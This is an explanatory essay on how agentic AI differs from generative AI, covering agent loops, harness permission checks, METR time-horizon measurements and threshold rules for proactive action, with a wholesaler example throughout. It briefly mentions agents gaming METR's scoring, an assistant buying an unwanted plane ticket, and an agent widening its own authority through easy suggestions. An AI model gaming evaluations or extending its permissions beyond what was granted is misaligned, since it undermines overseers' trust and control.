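# Agentic AI and generative AI: how systems that act on their own initiative change what counts as a strategic asset

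## What generative AI, agentic AI and strategic assets are

Generative AI produces text, images or code in response to an input. Agentic AI uses the same kind of model to pursue a goal through a series of actions, and some agentic systems also decide when to act. The word "agentic" came into common use only around 2024, although computer scientists were already arguing in the 1990s about what an agent is. The newer question for businesses is whether such systems change which resources count as strategic assets, the term management scholars use for resources that give a firm a lasting advantage over its rivals.

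Suppose a wholesaler has promised a shop twelve crates of glassware for Thursday, and on Wednesday the carrier's truck breaks down. A clerk who has heard about the breakdown can ask a generative model for an apology and get back a polite draft. The clerk still has to send it, and the glassware still hasn't been delivered. An agent with access to the wholesaler's systems can detect the delay from the carrier's tracking feed, book a second carrier, credit the shop's account and change the delivery date in the order records. It may also write the apology, using the same model the clerk used.

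### The basic terms

A generative model is a trained system that produces text, images or code in response to an input. An agent is a system in which a model repeatedly chooses actions and carries them out through tools to reach a goal. A tool call is one such action taken through software, such as a database query or a payment. The harness is the software around the model that runs this loop and handles tools, memory and permissions. A permission is a recorded authorisation that specifies what the agent may do, to what, and until when. The agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, here the wholesaler.

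Autonomy is how far a system can carry out a task without a person stepping in. A system shows initiative when it chooses to start work, or to pick a goal within its remit, that nobody specifically requested. A system can have either without the other, though people often confuse them because some systems, like the glassware agent, have both.

| | Little autonomy | Much autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **No initiative** | Drafts an apology when the clerk asks for one | Gets the instruction "sort out the late order" and does everything else alone |
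| **Initiative** | Flags the delay unasked, suggests another carrier, then waits | Picks up the delay and fixes it within its permissions |

The trigger, meaning whatever sets the work off, also matters. It can be a request, a schedule, an outside event or the agent's own review of the situation. Responding to an outside event is not enough to count as initiative. If the wholesaler has written a rule that every delay of more than a day leads to a rebooking, the tracking feed only sets off work that a person ordered in advance. The agent shows initiative when it has a broad remit, such as keeping customers supplied, and the model selects this breakdown as something to act on.

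Popular explanations of agentic AI tend to overlook who takes the initiative. *Agentic AI vs. generative AI*, an explainer from the business software company Red Hat, calls agentic AI "proactive" and generative AI "reactive". Its example is a sales representative who wants to send follow-up emails. The representative sets a rule that whenever a customer record is marked "Follow-up required", the system should wait two business days and send an email. The system then looks up the customer's history, has a generative model write the text, shows the draft to the representative, and after approval sends the email and logs it. This automation is useful, but the system doesn't act on its own initiative, because the representative wrote the rule, marked the record and approved the draft.

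In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, a review of 21 peer-reviewed papers, Raji and Bashir (2026) draw the same contrast with a travel example. A generative model suggests an itinerary, while an agentic system also makes the bookings and checks them against the traveller's other commitments. Here too the systems differ in autonomy, because the traveller asked for the trip in both cases.

Autonomy also depends partly on how an agent is set up. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a framework for developers, treats it as something to adjust for each use. The wholesaler could have a clerk approve every booking the glassware agent makes, or let the agent book freely up to a spending limit, without changing the model.

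### A matter of degree

People have argued about what counts as an agent for at least thirty years. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) collected ten definitions from universities and companies and tested several of them on a payroll program, which nobody wanted to call an agent. Some of the definitions failed to exclude it. If an agent is anything that senses its environment and acts on it, then every program is an agent, provided that reading input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting.

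Franklin and Graesser's own definition has more conditions. An autonomous agent is part of an environment, which it senses and acts on over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", thereby affecting what it will sense later. The payroll program does not qualify because its output does not normally change its later input, and because it runs once and waits to be called again. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, though one that monitored and corrected text as the user typed might qualify. A thermostat also qualifies. Franklin and Graesser accepted this and conceded that the class was probably too large to be useful without further properties.

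They listed "autonomous" (in control of its own actions) and "pro-active" (not simply acting in response to the environment) as separate properties, so the distinction between autonomy and initiative is not new. But under their definition every agent has both, so they couldn't use the difference to tell agents apart. An agent's "agenda" could also be one that a programmer designed in, just as the thermostat's agenda is the temperature somebody set.

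In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, treat being agentic as a matter of degree rather than drawing a boundary. They define "agenticness" as how far a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision", and divide it into four components.

- **Goal complexity** covers how hard the goal would be for a person and how wide a range of goals the system can reach. A system that answers questions across law and programming has more of it than one that only sorts texts into those two piles.
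- **Environmental complexity** covers the settings in which the system can succeed, including how many tools or parties are involved and how long the work takes. A program that plays any board game expertly ranks above one that plays only chess.
- **Adaptability** is how well the system copes with the unexpected. Rule-based customer service software has less of it than a human representative.
- **Independent execution** is how reliably the system reaches its goals with limited human intervention, as a car does when it can drive itself under certain conditions.

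Shavit and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant asked to help bake a good chocolate cake that evening. It works out the ingredients, finds sellers and has everything delivered with a printed recipe. They also describe a failure, in which an assistant whose user wants supplies for a Japanese cheesecake buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user finds out too late for a refund. In both examples a person sets the goal, and Shavit and colleagues say they generally have such systems in mind, rather than ones that set their own goals. Their scale is therefore a good measure of autonomy but a poor one of initiative, because a system could score highly on all four components without ever starting anything unasked.

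Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, built a more detailed scale. Their typology has eight dimensions, each with a non-agentic baseline, a basic and a more sophisticated agentic level, and a speculative top level for general intelligence. They also give initiative more weight. Their example of a non-agentic system is an analytical tool that produces insights only when a person starts it. Their agentic example is GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that follows an engineer's work and generates or modifies code as the work changes. But they don't list initiative separately among the four conditions of agency from which they start (interactivity, autonomy, adaptability and being guided by goals). The literature they drew on contains little about initiative. Of the twelve earlier surveys they searched for characteristics, they credit five with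 some treatment of autonomous operation, and only one with a scale of interaction that reaches proactive engagement.

The typology's overall structure held up when tested on 43 real systems, but this is weaker support than it sounds because OpenAI's Deep Research, itself an AI agent, picked the systems, sorted them into the categories and then proposed the revisions.

Official bodies have not agreed on definitions either. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* uses "AI agent" for a system that perceives and acts with some autonomy, and "agentic AI" generally for several coordinated agents that divide up longer and more open-ended work. By those definitions, the glassware agent, working alone, is an AI agent but not agentic AI. Shavit and colleagues would call it agentic if it scored highly enough. Singapore's government published a framework for agentic AI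 in January 2026 that, as quoted by Raji and Bashir, acknowledges that "there is no consensus on what defines an agent". An earlier workshop report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, dealt with the same difficulty by describing characteristics of "increasingly agentic" systems.

This makes surveys of adoption hard to interpret. Raji and Bashir cite figures from the consultancy KPMG that put the share of organisations deploying agents at about 11% in the first quarter of 2025 and 42% in the third. Some of that growth is surely real. But a company that had given its staff a chatbot with web search could answer such a survey either way, and its answer might change between quarters while its software stayed the same.

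The graded usage, in which agentic AI is AI that works as an agent to some degree, fits the products best. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes the low end as systems that only aid human decisions or produce outputs without acting in the world. Ordinary chat products are already above that level. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run a web search when a question seems to need one and use the results in the answer, which Red Hat calls a primitive form of agentic AI. Shavit and colleagues noted that a system becomes more agentic when developers add tools to its language model, such as browsing or the ability to run code.

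Agentic AI usually builds on generative AI rather than competing with it. Most current agents call a generative model repeatedly, whereas a simple drafting tool calls one once. A firm choosing between "generative" and "agentic" AI is mostly deciding how much to build around the model and how much to let it access and change.

### What makes an asset strategic

In *Strategic Assets and Organizational Rent*, Amit and Schoemaker (1993) define strategic assets as the resources and capabilities that are "difficult to trade and imitate, scarce, appropriable and specialized" and that give a firm its competitive advantage. Many other useful things a firm owns give it no such advantage. Resources are the stocks of things a firm owns or controls, and capabilities are its capacity to use them. "Appropriable" means that the firm itself can keep the earnings. Their examples of strategic assets include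 reputation, relationships between buyers and sellers, better access to distribution channels, and an installed base of users.

The most familiar test comes from *Firm resources and sustained competitive advantage* (Barney, 1991), which assumes that firms hold different resources and that the differences last. A resource can then support a lasting advantage only if it is valuable, rare, hard to imitate and hard to substitute. The wholesaler's vans are valuable but not rare, because any competitor can lease vans. A warehouse beside the region's only motorway junction is valuable, rare and impossible to copy, but rail is a substitute if it lets a rival reach the same customers just as cheaply.

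Whether competitors can imitate an asset is usually the hard part to judge. In the BCG Henderson Institute's *Is Your Strategy a Source of Sustained Competitive Advantage?*, Barney and Martin Reeves use Toyota's lean production system as an example. Toyota has let competitors tour its factories and study its methods, and they have largely copied the tangible parts, but many still lag behind on quality. Barney and Reeves attribute this to relationships of trust between Toyota's managers, workers, suppliers and customers, which took decades to form and which visitors cannot copy.

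That explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact, and trust is easy to credit because it is so hard to measure. Amit and Schoemaker acknowledged that the resources that decide profits in an industry become clear only in hindsight and change over time. Barney and Reeves likewise accept that a new technology can turn an old advantage into a handicap. Any list of the agent era's strategic assets made today is therefore a forecast.

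In a 1986 paper, David Teece asked why firms that create something new so often fail to profit from it. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of that paper, begins with the CAT scanner, which the British company EMI introduced in the United States in 1973. Teece ranks the scanner as the greatest advance in radiology since the discovery of X-rays. EMI had lost its market lead within six years, and by the eighth year it had left the business to later entrants.

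Teece's explanation rests on complementary assets, which are what else a technology needs to earn money, such as manufacturing, marketing and after-sales support. Some are generic, such as a running-shoe factory, which needs little special equipment apart from the moulds for the soles. Others are specialised, meaning that either the technology or the asset depends on the other, or cospecialised, meaning that each depends on the other. Mazda's rotary engine, for example, needed its own repair facilities, and those facilities were of little use without the engine. When rivals can easily copy the core technology, generic assets offer no protection because everyone can get them, so the profit tends to go to whoever controls the specialised ones.

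An agent that every wholesaler can rent on the same terms seems useful but not rare, like another van. On Teece's reasoning, one should then look at the assets that complement it. One candidate is the firm's operating records, its history of cases, exceptions, decisions and outcomes, from which an agent could learn that one shop never accepts deliveries after noon. Another is delegated access, the agent's use of an account or system under rights that its principal already holds. Without this access, the agent cannot book the second carrier. A third is a low verification cost, meaning that the firm spends little to establish that the agent's work is correct and acceptable.

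There is reason to expect that giving a system initiative changes which resources pass Barney's test. A clerk who asks a system to write an apology supplies the facts and reads the result. If an agent starts work on its own, the firm needs to have current records and access in place beforehand, and it needs a way to check work that nobody knew was under way. But an agent that acts only on request also needs much of this if it has enough autonomy. To separate the effect of initiative from that of autonomy, one could compare two agents with the same tools in the same business, one that waits for instructions and one that doesn't. If the same records, access and checks determine the results of both, then autonomy explains any change in what counts as a strategic asset, and initiative adds little.

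## How an agent carries a workflow from goal to result

An agent works in much the same way whether a clerk gave it the goal or it chose the goal itself. The model proposes one action at a time and gets the result before it proposes the next. This repetition accounts for most of what an agent can do beyond a single model response, and for most of the ways it fails.

### The action loop

A language model can only produce output. It can't query a database or pay a carrier. When an agent books a truck, the model writes a structured request with the name of a tool and the details to pass to it, and the harness acts on that request. One turn of the loop goes like this:

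1. The harness assembles the context, which includes the goal, any standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and whatever it has kept from earlier turns.
2. The model reads all this and either proposes a tool call or gives a final answer.
3. The harness compares the proposed call with the agent's permissions, then runs it, refuses it or holds it until a person approves.
4. The tool's output goes back into the context. So does an error message or a refusal, which lets the model try something else.
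5. The harness updates the agent's memory, for instance by saving a booking reference.
6. If no stopping condition applies, the harness starts another turn.

The simplest stopping condition is a final answer from the model, but a model can give one before the job is finished. Developers therefore also limit turns, time or spending, and sometimes test the result, for example by checking that the delivery date in the order records matches the carrier's booking.

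In the earlier example of the wholesaler's late glassware, a clerk tells the agent on Wednesday to sort out the order. The agent may spend up to £200 on transport and credit a customer up to £50.

| | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the carrier's tracking feed | Truck off the road, crates back at the carrier's depot, no new date |
| 2 | Read the order and the shop's customer record | Twelve crates promised for Thursday; the shop takes no deliveries after noon |
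| 3 | Request quotes from other carriers | Thursday at 3 p.m. for £90, or Friday at 9 a.m. for £120 |
| 4 | Book the Friday delivery | No reply; the connection times out |
| 5 | List current bookings with that carrier | The booking exists and has a reference number |
| 6 | Credit the shop's account with £40 | Done, within the limit |
| 7 | Change the delivery date in the order records | Done |
| 8 | Email the shop with the new time and the credit | Sent |

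The Thursday quote in call 3 is cheaper and earlier, and the agent has reason to reject it only because call 2 returned the note about noon. If the agent had simply tried again after the timeout in call 4, it would have booked two trucks. Nobody could have written out the right sequence on Wednesday morning, because several choices depend on results that didn't exist yet.

A single model response to the clerk's request could at best have written the apology in call 8, but without a real delivery time, because no delivery had been booked. If the model had made up a time, the shop would have waited on Friday for a truck that wasn't coming.

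### What the harness adds

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and it normally retains nothing from one call to the next unless the harness supplies it again. Eight calls fit easily within that limit, but for a job with thousands of results, the harness saves notes outside the model and replaces older history with a summary, a technique called compaction. Such choices affect results even when the model stays the same. OpenAI raised the score of its GPT-5.6 model on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, by changing two settings to retain the model's earlier reasoning and turn on compaction. Compaction also carries a risk, because the summary may leave out the one line about deliveries after noon.

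Some harnesses also let an agent start sub-agents, which are model loops with their own context and usually a narrower job. The wholesaler's agent could have one sub-agent compare thirty carriers and return only the best two quotes. This keeps the main agent's context short and lets several searches run at once. But the main agent then relies on a report it can't easily check, and if the sub-agent never received the note about noon, its best quote may be useless.

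An agent can safely repeat a failed database query, but if it retries a payment, it may pay twice. A well-built harness attaches a unique reference to each payment so that the bank can recognise a duplicate, or makes the agent check what happened before retrying, as in call 5.

The permission check belongs in the harness for a similar reason. A developer can write "never spend more than £200" in the model's instructions, and the model will usually comply, but a check in the software blocks a £300 booking every time, regardless of the model's reasoning about how urgently the shop needs its glasses.

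A test of an agent therefore measures a model and a harness together. Before measuring a new model, the nonprofit evaluator METR tries it on a small development set of tasks, chooses a suitable harness (METR's word is "scaffold") and fixes spurious failures, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A company that uses the same model with a worse harness should expect worse results.

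Someone also has to connect the agent to the tracking feed, the order records and the carriers' booking systems. Without a common standard, developers write a separate connector for each combination, so five agent products and twenty business systems could need a hundred connectors. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, released such a standard, the Model Context Protocol, in November 2024. It reduces the hundred connectors to twenty-five pieces of software, one for each product and one for each system. The owner of each system runs a program called a server, which lists the available tools with a name, a description and an input format for each. Any harness with a matching client can fetch that list, pass it to the model and send calls in the standard form.

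The protocol makes connecting easier, but the carrier still decides who gets an account, and the wholesaler still decides what its agent may do with one. A shared format also does not guarantee that a tool works well or that its provider describes it honestly, which matters because the description goes straight into the model's context. Since rivals can use the same servers, a wholesaler gains little lasting advantage from connecting this way.

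### Why long workflows fail

If a workflow has twenty independent steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and the result is right only if every step is, the chance of a right result is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At the same rate, the eight calls in the glassware case would all succeed about 66% of the time. To complete all twenty steps without an error 95% of the time, an agent would need to succeed at each step roughly 99.7% of the time.

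Catching errors helps a great deal. Say the harness catches 80% of them and the agent retries the failed step once, with the same 95% chance of success. The probability that a step comes out right is then

0.95 + (0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.988

and the probability for all twenty is 0.988²⁰, or about 79%. The failure rate for the whole workflow has dropped from 64% to 21%.

Each step still goes wrong 1.2% of the time, and 1.0 of those 1.2 percentage points are errors that the harness missed on the first attempt. Most failed workflows therefore look finished, so finding them requires human review, which adds to the cost.

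Both calculations assume that steps fail independently and that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. Neither assumption holds in practice. For example, METR reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying could help only with that last group.

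An agent that misreads a customer record because the record is ambiguous will probably misread it again on a retry. If a retry works only 50% of the time instead of 95%, the reliability of each step falls to 97% and that of the twenty-step workflow to about 54%, which removes much of the benefit of catching errors. The harness can still stop and ask a person when a retry fails, which is better than carrying on.

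Dependence between steps can also make the overall success rate higher than the simple calculation suggests. If half of a firm's 20-step workflows are routine, with 99% reliability at each step, and half are awkward, with 91%, the average step still succeeds 95% of the time. But about 82% of the routine workflows and 15% of the awkward ones succeed, so the overall rate is 48% rather than the 36% that the simple calculation gives. A firm that could tell the two groups apart in advance could give agents only the routine half, where the success rate is much higher than either overall figure.

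Errors also carry over from one step to the next. An agent that reads the wrong delivery date at the second step may complete every later step correctly but for the wrong day, and a later check against its own updated records will not reveal the mistake. The 36% figure is useful as a warning about length, but it is not a sound basis for predicting how a particular agent will perform.

### How much agents can finish alone

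METR produces the best-known measurements of how long a task agents can complete. For most tasks, it pays people with professional experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the work, and defines the task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times. Agents then attempt each task six times, with limits on time and on how much text they can process. Reviewers look for runs in which an agent gamed the scoring instead of doing the work.

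From the results METR fits a curve for each agent that relates the chance of success to the human time. In its standard logistic form the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is how long the task takes a person and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The value h is the agent's "50% time horizon", the task length at which the curve gives it an even chance. It measures difficulty and not running time. An agent with a five-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for five hours, and on tasks it completes it is typically several times faster than a person.

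These horizons have grown quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. By then METR's tasks had become too easy to distinguish the best models well, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* in November 2026. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length is doubling roughly every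 3.6 months. Cotra says it doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025.

The trend is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, counting the attempts in which people failed raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

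Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people about two to thirty minutes, the longer ones were barely harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. Extending an AI system's horizon from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than extending it from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

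For a business, the choice of tasks matters more than the statistics. METR's original tasks are self-contained, well specified and automatically scored by software. The people whose times set the human baseline were new to the work. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors, and warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do eight hours of an experienced employee's job. Agents did worse on messier tasks in the original study, and in later work their success rate dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

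Data from inside a company can avoid some of these limits because it covers tasks that people wanted done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform for the company's own researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates below, which are for tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

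| Research task | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% in March | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% in March | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | – | 25% |

The figures in the last two rows cover August to mid-October. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated between March and October, so the rise can't be attributed to better agents alone. People tend to delegate harder work as their tools get better, which would make the rise understate the agents' improvement, but they also learn which jobs to avoid delegating, which would have the opposite effect.

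Interpreted as a time horizon, OpenAI's October figures would imply a 50% chance of success on tasks very roughly two hours long, compared with about a working week on METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at 80% success, a more likely standard for unsupervised work. Naam converted models' scores on a general capability index into METR-style horizons and found them 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data implied for matched models, and 41 times as long as Google's data implied.

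The exact multiples deserve some scepticism, since they rest on a conversion between two different measures. An 80% threshold is also sensitive to the mix of tasks. If more than a fifth of what researchers delegate is impossible as they describe it, no agent can reach 80% at any length. Naam's essay discusses this objection among others. But the gap is large enough, and METR's own caveats support it clearly enough, that a horizon of a working week does not justify leaving an agent alone with a week of ordinary work.

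### Handing over a whole workflow

An agent can become excellent at most of a workflow and still be unable to finish it, so the difference between the 79% and 25% success rates matters more than their average. Suppose a job needs one task of each kind and the outcomes are independent. An agent would complete the job about 20% of the time. Perfecting the stronger task would raise that only to 25%, whereas getting the weaker one to 50% would double it to about 40%.

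Agents tend to be weakest at steps where nobody can quickly check the answer. Developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which works well in coding and mathematics but less well where success is vague or slow to appear. In work covered by METR's November update, for example, staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and, Newsroom America reports, considered none of the results useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

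In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) got a similar result after testing six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

In the glassware case, it is easy to check whether the agent read the feed and changed the order date correctly, but harder to judge whether £40 is the right credit. A phone call from the owner might be better for a shop that has had three late deliveries this year, so an agent could complete all eight tool calls without a technical error and still lose the customer.

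The obvious response is to have a person handle the weak step. The agent would gather the facts and prepare the booking, the clerk would decide what to offer the shop, and the agent would do the rest. This is already close to how people use agents on longer jobs. Between January and July 2026, agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of their successes on tasks that would take an OpenAI researcher four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

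Agents can be very valuable on those terms. EconoTimes describes a survey in which the median OpenAI researcher, answering a hypothetical question, said they would give up 30% of their team's computing capacity, or 40% of its headcount, to keep its coding agents. Yet these agents fail to complete more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks alone. Researchers at an AI company are unusually well placed to use them because they can often spot a bad result and know how to fix it.

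To find its own weak steps, which aren't in OpenAI's or METR's figures, a wholesaler can run an agent on past cases whose outcomes it knows, with payments and emails switched off, and compare the agent's choices with what the staff did and how customers reacted. This test requires records of exceptions as well as routine orders. If the firm recorded only "delivered Friday", it can't discover that its agent would have sent the truck on Thursday.

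## How a system decides to act without being asked

In the glassware example, a clerk decided that the late order needed attention, and the agent worked out how to deal with it. An agent with initiative also decides what needs attention. It has to pick out the news of the broken-down truck from everything else that reaches the wholesaler's systems that day, judge whether anyone wants help with it, and choose how far to go before involving a person.

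### What counts as initiative

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, define initiative by comparing what a system does with what its instructions already required. An action counts as "proactive" if it meets four conditions:

1. The system introduces something that its instructions did not entail, such as an opportunity to help, a time to act, a subgoal, a search for information or a commitment to an outside party.
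2. The system was free to do something else, such as stay silent.
3. It chose the action because of what it believed about the user's aims, the situation and the likely consequences.
4. Its aim includes a benefit that the user would endorse, or a benefit to a shared task.

A reminder that a user set for 9 a.m. fails the first condition, because the user chose the time and the message. An alert that a hospital's rules require a system to send fails the second, because the system could not choose to withhold it.

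By this definition, the same action can show initiative under one instruction and none under another. When the clerk says "sort out the late order" and the agent gives the shop a £40 credit, the agent shows some initiative, even though the clerk started the work, because the instruction left that commitment open. Choosing the wording of the email doesn't count as initiative, because it is part of the job. If the clerk had said "rebook the order and credit the shop £40", the credit would have shown no initiative either.

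A system can take initiative without a long memory or complex planning. For example, it can warn of an immediate hazard without any stored history. A system that searches ten years of records after a request is still only responding.

The fourth condition limits this definition to helpful initiative. An agent that messages a customer unasked to sell them something they don't need has still chosen to start work, and its principal would want to know. The first three conditions are enough to identify what a system starts on its own.

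### Four choices and one hard limit

Tang and colleagues give the agent four kinds of action. When the tracking feed shows the breakdown, the wholesaler's agent can stay silent and keep watching, ask the clerk whether the shop can wait until Friday, assist by showing the clerk two carriers' quotes, or act by booking one. These actions differ in more than boldness, since a question takes up the clerk's time but leaves the clerk in control, while a booking saves that time but may be hard to undo.

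The agent estimates most of what it needs for this choice, including what the clerk wants, how urgent the problem is and whether the clerk is busy. It must not estimate its permissions, which Tang and colleagues keep in a separate ledger that only a verified event can change, such as the clerk granting, changing or withdrawing consent. If the agent doesn't have permission to book trucks, it can still ask for that permission.

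This strictness is needed because behaviour is poor evidence of consent. A clerk who has accepted ten suggested bookings in a row evidently liked those ten, but may have checked each one carefully and may want to keep checking. If ten acceptances counted as permission, an agent could also widen its own authority by making easy suggestions first.

Tang and colleagues remove unauthorised actions from the agent's list of possible actions before it compares them. If the agent instead weighed a missing permission against the expected benefit, a large enough benefit would outweigh it, and the agent itself estimates that benefit. They also remove actions whose chance of causing severe harm exceeds a set limit, even when the agent has permission for them.

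### When acting is worth the risk

The rule for the actions that remain long predates language models. In 1999, Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that examined each email as the user opened it. "Mixed initiative" means that either the person or the software can take the lead. LookOut used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment without asking.

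Let p be the probability that the user wants the action. The false-alarm cost, C_FA, is how much worse it is to act than to do nothing when the user doesn't want the action. The cost of a miss, C_miss, is how much worse it is to do nothing than to act when the user does want it. The expected loss from acting is then (1 − p) × C_FA, and the expected loss from doing nothing is p × C_miss. Acting is better when

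p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_FA

which rearranges to

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

Horvitz states the rule in terms of how good each of the four possible outcomes is for the user, but only these two differences affect the threshold.

Suppose an agent at a café notices on Thursday evening that nobody has sent the usual pastry order for Friday. If the owner wants the pastries and they don't arrive, the café loses $36 in profit. Messaging the owner wastes $4 worth of their attention if they have already decided not to order. The agent should therefore send the message if the probability that the owner wants the pastries is above 4 / (4 + 36), or 10%.

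The agent could instead place the order itself. The pastries cost $400, the bakery accepts no cancellations, and if the café is closed on Friday, they will all be wasted. The threshold for placing the order is therefore 400 / (400 + 36), or about 92%. An agent that puts the chance at 60% should send the message but not place the order, although its evidence is the same for both.

The two calculations each compare one action with doing nothing. Horvitz also adds asking as a third option, which produces two thresholds, one between silence and asking and another between asking and acting. If the question costs the owner $4 whatever the answer is, and the owner always answers correctly and in time, the expected losses look like this:

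| Chance the café wants the pastries | Stay silent | Ask | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.80 | $4.00 | $380.00 |
| 50% | $18.00 | $4.00 | $200.00 |
| 95% | $34.20 | $4.00 | $20.00 |
| 99.5% | $35.82 | $4.00 | $2.00 |

Asking becomes better than silence at about 11%, slightly above the earlier 10% because even a welcome question now costs $4. Ordering becomes better than silence at 92% but better than asking only at 99%, so an agent that compares ordering only with silence will order too often. If the owner is asleep and the bakery stops taking orders at midnight, asking no longer helps and the 92% threshold applies again.

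Waiting can also be better than any of these options. Suppose the owner is at dinner, so a question now would cost $10, but in an hour it will cost $4 and still leave time to order. At a 60% chance, never asking would cost $21.60 on average, so asking now is better than never asking, but waiting an hour to ask is better still. Tang and colleagues account for this by including the chance to step in later in the value of staying silent. LookOut had a simple version. Horvitz measured how long people spent on messages before turning to their calendars, and found that the program needed to wait longer before offering help when messages were longer.

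The rule assumes that the agent is considering the right question. The café's agent might be 99% sure about the pastry order because the café has placed it every Friday for two years, even though the owner has just agreed over the phone to switch to another bakery. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Position*, argue that a system can be confident while having an incomplete picture of the task, and that such confidence doesn't justify acting. They draw on research that finds employees' initiative most useful where they have discretion and can correct mistakes. That is a reason for an agent acting unasked to prefer work that somebody can undo, such as drafting an order, however high the probability.

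### A test of the threshold rule

Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, applied a version of the rule to a language model. Their system, also called PRISM, estimates two probabilities, one that the user needs help and another that the user would accept an offer of it. It makes an offer only if

p_accept ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + p_need × C_miss)

With the café's costs of $4 and $36, the chance of acceptance must reach 10% if the need is certain, 18% if the need is 50% likely, and about 53% if it is 10% likely. Need and acceptance have separate probabilities because people often accept help they didn't need at that moment. When Fu and colleagues made the system treat every need as certain, 62.5% of its offers were false alarms.

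If the estimated acceptance is within 0.1 of the threshold, PRISM runs a longer reasoning step before it decides. This happened in about 11% of cases. Using the longer step in these cases reduced false alarms from 28.9% of offers to 21.2% and added only about 20 milliseconds to the slower responses.

Fu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,800 examples with guidance from a larger model. They tested it on 233 held-out clips from ProactiveBench, a collection of computer and daily-life activity in which the system must decide at each point whether to offer help.

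| System | Wanted help that it offered | Offers that were false alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier proactive agent (Qwen2-7B) | 100% | 50.2% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-8B without PRISM | 73.8% | 26.7% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-8B with PRISM | 98.9% | 22.9% | 86.6% |

F1 combines the share of wanted help that a system offered with the share of its offers that were right. Fu and colleagues emphasise that PRISM more than halved false alarms compared with the earlier agent. But the two systems use different underlying models, and the newer model had already lowered false alarms to 26.7% without PRISM. PRISM itself helped more by stopping the model from missing a quarter of the occasions when people wanted help.

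Three language models decided by majority vote which offers were right. They agreed with a human panel on 89% of a sample of events, and human experts who judged PRISM directly put its false-alarm rate at 25.9%, so the result doesn't depend much on who judged it.

When Fu and colleagues tried the rule on Qwen3-8B before training the model to give reliable probabilities, the rule scored an F1 of 70.3%, compared with 80.7% for a fixed threshold of 50%. A threshold of 92% protects the café only if the café wants the pastries about 92% of the time when the agent gives that figure. Such probabilities are called calibrated, and checking them requires a record of past cases that includes whether people wanted help.

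### How well current agents choose

ProactiveBench mostly tests isolated offers. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) introduces Proactivity-Gym, which follows an agent through ten scenarios of seven to ten simulated days each. Every scenario has three simulated users with different preferences about how far the agent should go. Oh, Do and colleagues tested 23 combinations of nine models and three harnesses.

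Task skill was scored separately from two kinds of judgement, timing and depth. The timing score measures whether the agent puts urgent work first and defers work that would compete with it. The depth score measures how often the agent goes as far as the user wants, whether that means preparing material quietly, suggesting something or carrying it out. Task skill correlated only weakly with timing (r = 0.31) and with depth (r = 0.34). Squared, these correlations mean that task skill accounts for about 10% of the variation in timing and 12% in depth.

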